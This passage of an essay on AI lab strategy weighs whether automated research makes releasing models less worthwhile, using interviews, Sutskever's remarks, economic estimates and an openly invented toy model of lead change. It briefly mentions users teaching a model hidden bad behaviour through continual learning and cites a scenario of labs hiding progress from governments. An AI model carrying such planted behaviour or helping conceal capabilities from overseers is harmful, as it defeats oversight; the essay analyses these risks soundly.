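A laboratory that never sells a model has little need to know how children, fraudsters or people in a crisis would use it. The failures that matter most to the laboratory are those of its research agents, which internal use already reveals. Automated research therefore makes public failure reports less valuable, but only while the model stays private. If the laboratory plans to release the model or its successor, it has only postponed discovering the failures that occur in public use, and the successor may have more of them.

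Continual learning would make it harder to find failures before a release. Patel notes that a model whose weights change every day is no longer the one the developer tested, and suggests that governments inspect laboratories every month or quarter instead. He also warns that users might deliberately teach the model hidden bad behaviour. A laboratory would need public use to discover such attacks, but it would face far fewer of them if it kept the model private, so discovering them hardly counts as a benefit of release.

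Ilya Sutskever gave other reasons for release on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. His company, Safe Superintelligence, planned a "straight shot", building a superintelligence without first selling weaker systems. This would protect its researchers from day-to-day market competition. But he said he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually and in advance. He argued that people need to see a very powerful AI working, because hardly anyone can imagine one from reading an essay. He expected that seeing one would make companies much more careful about safety and make governments and the public want to act. He added that his change of mind might affect the company's plans.

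These benefits go mostly to the public. Government attention may even harm the laboratory. According to *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, one reason a company might hide its progress is fear that a government might shut it down, slow it or take it over. Sutskever's argument can therefore be a good reason for society to want releases without being a reason for a company to make them.

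One of his points does concern the laboratory itself. He thinks of a superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who can learn to be a programmer or a doctor but does not yet know how, so releasing it would begin a period of trial and error. Even the straight shot would then include a gradual release, although the laboratory could wait much longer before starting it.

### The researchers who remain

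Automation would seem to reduce the hiring benefit of release most directly, but a laboratory that needs fewer researchers may have a greater need for good ones. Fifteen of the people whom Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought that recognising good ideas was harder than producing them. Another said that most ideas are mediocre and a few are very valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart.

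Good judgement becomes more valuable when AI agents can carry out more experiments. In an invented example, an experienced researcher's judgement raises the share of successful experiments from 10 to 12 percent. A laboratory that runs 100 experiments a month then gets two more successes, or 20 more if agents allow it to run 1,000.

Forethought's article makes a bolder estimate about the point when AI systems working alone would make as much progress as human researchers working alone. Because each is strong where the other is weak, Forethought suggests that together they might make perhaps ten times as much progress as the humans alone. If so, a laboratory that lost all its researchers at that point would lose about 90 percent of its progress. The estimate is speculative, and the advantage would be temporary, since Forethought also expects human researchers to become obsolete later.

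The total value of hiring depends on whether researchers' individual value rises faster than their number falls. In the earlier hypothetical example, a weak release forced Meta to pay 100 researchers an extra $2 million a year each, or $200 million in total. If automation left only 20 such positions but a good researcher became five times as valuable, Meta might have to pay each an extra $10 million a year, which would still total $200 million.

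However, the people in those 20 positions would probably be well-known scientists, and the laboratory could show each of them its private model. A heavily automated laboratory would have the least need for the newcomers a public model attracts. Automation may therefore make a public release less useful for hiring, while hiring itself remains important.

Some laboratories may also need public products less because they employ fewer people. In six interviews, interviewees raised the loss of jobs or human relevance as a concern. One professor said that self-improving AI would leave companies needing fewer researchers, and that "you become irrelevant". If that happens, hiring will stop being a reason for release.

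### Money and chips

AI workers do not reduce the need for money in the same way, because they need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers a main case of $10 billion to $100 billion, which is comparable with the largest privately funded construction projects. It cites the Channel Tunnel, at $21 billion in current money, and the Gorgon gas project in Australia, at $54 billion. Anthropic's share sale showed that investors can supply such sums to a company with fast-growing sales, but laboratories without products have raised far less.

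The post suggests that a laboratory could also raise money from a private model by selling limited access to industries in which one person's intellectual work is worth a great deal, such as quantitative finance, or by competing in those industries directly. A trading firm would probably pay more for a model that its rivals did not have. Payments from a few such customers could also show investors that the model does something useful.

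Sutskever, by contrast, argued in the 2025 interview that Safe Superintelligence's computing power for research was closer to that of larger companies than its $3 billion in funding suggested, because those companies spend much of their money on chips to serve customers, and on engineers, salespeople and product features. Patel replied that OpenAI alone reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than Safe Superintelligence had raised in total. Sutskever answered that OpenAI had to divide this among many kinds of work. Serving customers diverts resources from research, but companies with customers may still have much more left for it.

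In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that a laboratory would be wrong to concentrate on research. They estimate that public and private research and development contributed about 0.4 percentage points to annual productivity growth in the United States from 1988 to 2022. Output per hour worked grew by about 1.9 percent a year, so research accounted for roughly a fifth of that growth. The country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. A model that can do research well enough to replace people could also do many other jobs, and the laboratory could charge for that work.

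Erdil and Barnett also argue that the company that pays for research captures only part of its value as profit. Their other argument is that most research jobs involve more than abstract reasoning, so AI will probably automate much ordinary work before it can take over research completely. They judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists perform need reasoning alone. This second argument fits AI research less well, because a researcher at a laboratory can do almost everything on a computer. Anthropic's measurements also suggest that AI research is among the first kinds of work to be heavily automated.

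A better AI model can help with every other job, including the next round of research, so average returns to research may understate what a laboratory gains from it. Erdil and Barnett reply that research also needs experiments, which need chips. If thinking and experiments complement each other, more and more automated thinking brings smaller and smaller gains. A standard economic formula shows how strong this effect can be. Let *E* be the amount of research thinking and *C* the computing power for experiments, and set both to 1 today:

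*research speed = (½·Eᵖ + ½·Cᵖ)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ*

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If *σ* were the same for AI research, *p* would be about −0.43. If both inputs also had equal weights of ½, an assumption made for this calculation, unlimited thinking with the same chips would make research only about five times as fast. If experiments had a weight of two-thirds, the limit would be about 2.6 times. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of *σ* for AI research, and if it is 1 or above, there is no such limit.

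If chips are the scarce input, automated research increases both what a lab loses and what it gains by releasing a model. Using chips to serve customers sets research back more, but the extra chips that investors pay for also advance it more.

### A toy model

A simple calculation can combine these effects. Suppose a laboratory and its closest rival would each make one month of progress per month if the laboratory kept its model private. If it releases the model, the laboratory's speed becomes 1 + *f* + *h* + *k* − *c* and the rival's becomes 1 + *r*. Over *T* months, the laboratory's lead changes by

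*change in lead = T · [(f + h + k) − (c + r)]*

Here *f* is the gain in research speed from users' feedback, *h* is the gain from easier hiring, and *k* is the gain from investors' confidence, mostly through more chips. *c* is the loss from diverting computing power to customers, and *r* is how much the rival speeds up by using, studying or distilling the model. A value of 0.05 means 5 percent more progress each month, or 5 percent less for *c*. *T* is 12 months. All the values in this table are invented.

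| Situation | *f* | *h* | *k* | *c* | *r* | Change in lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People do most of the research | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | +0.7 months |
| AI does most of the research | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −1.9 months |
| AI does most of the research, and models learn on the job | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | +0.7 months |

In the first row, release adds 0.19 months of lead per month and takes away 0.13, so the laboratory gains 0.06, or about 0.7 months in a year. In the second row, release adds 0.14 and takes away 0.30, so the laboratory loses lead. Feedback and hiring are worth less, but the larger change is in the amount taken away, because the laboratory could otherwise use its chips for automated research and the rival can use the released model for the same purpose. The third row changes only *f*, the value of feedback. Raising it to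 0.25 would restore the original gain, but that is more than eight times its value in the second row. The public studies of user feedback report nothing close to that increase, although they did not test models that learn continually.

A laboratory can also release a weaker model, which helps the rival less. If this reduced *r* from 0.15 to 0.05 in the second row and changed nothing else, the laboratory would lose 0.7 months instead of 1.9. Even if *r* fell to zero, it would still lose about 0.1 months, because diverting computing power would set it back more than the benefits would move it forward. A weaker model usually takes less computing power to run, though, and if *c* were 0.08 and *r* were 0.05, the laboratory would gain about 0.1 months. That gain would disappear if investors were slightly less impressed and *k* fell from 0.10 to 0.09.

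In the third row the weaker model also has to produce useful feedback. Reducing *r* to 0.05 there raises the gain from 0.7 to 1.9 months if *f* stays at 0.25. But people would not bring their hardest work to the weaker model, and some of what they taught it might not carry over to the private one. If *f* fell to 0.15, the advantage over releasing the best model would be gone. In general, releasing the weaker model is better whenever

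*reduction in r + reduction in c > reduction in f + h + k*

The toy model omits revenue, which pays for most laboratories' chips, and the harm that releases and failures do to other people. It treats the five effects as separate, although money from investors can buy chips to replace those that serve customers. The value of *r* depends on what else is on the market, and would be close to zero if another company already sold an equally good model. The toy model also holds the rates constant, although a faster laboratory would presumably build a better model and become faster still.

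It also ignores timing. A rival can start using a released model the same day, but a laboratory may wait many months between raising money and running new chips. If the investor benefit in the first row arrived only after six months, the gain over the year would fall from 0.7 months to 0.1.
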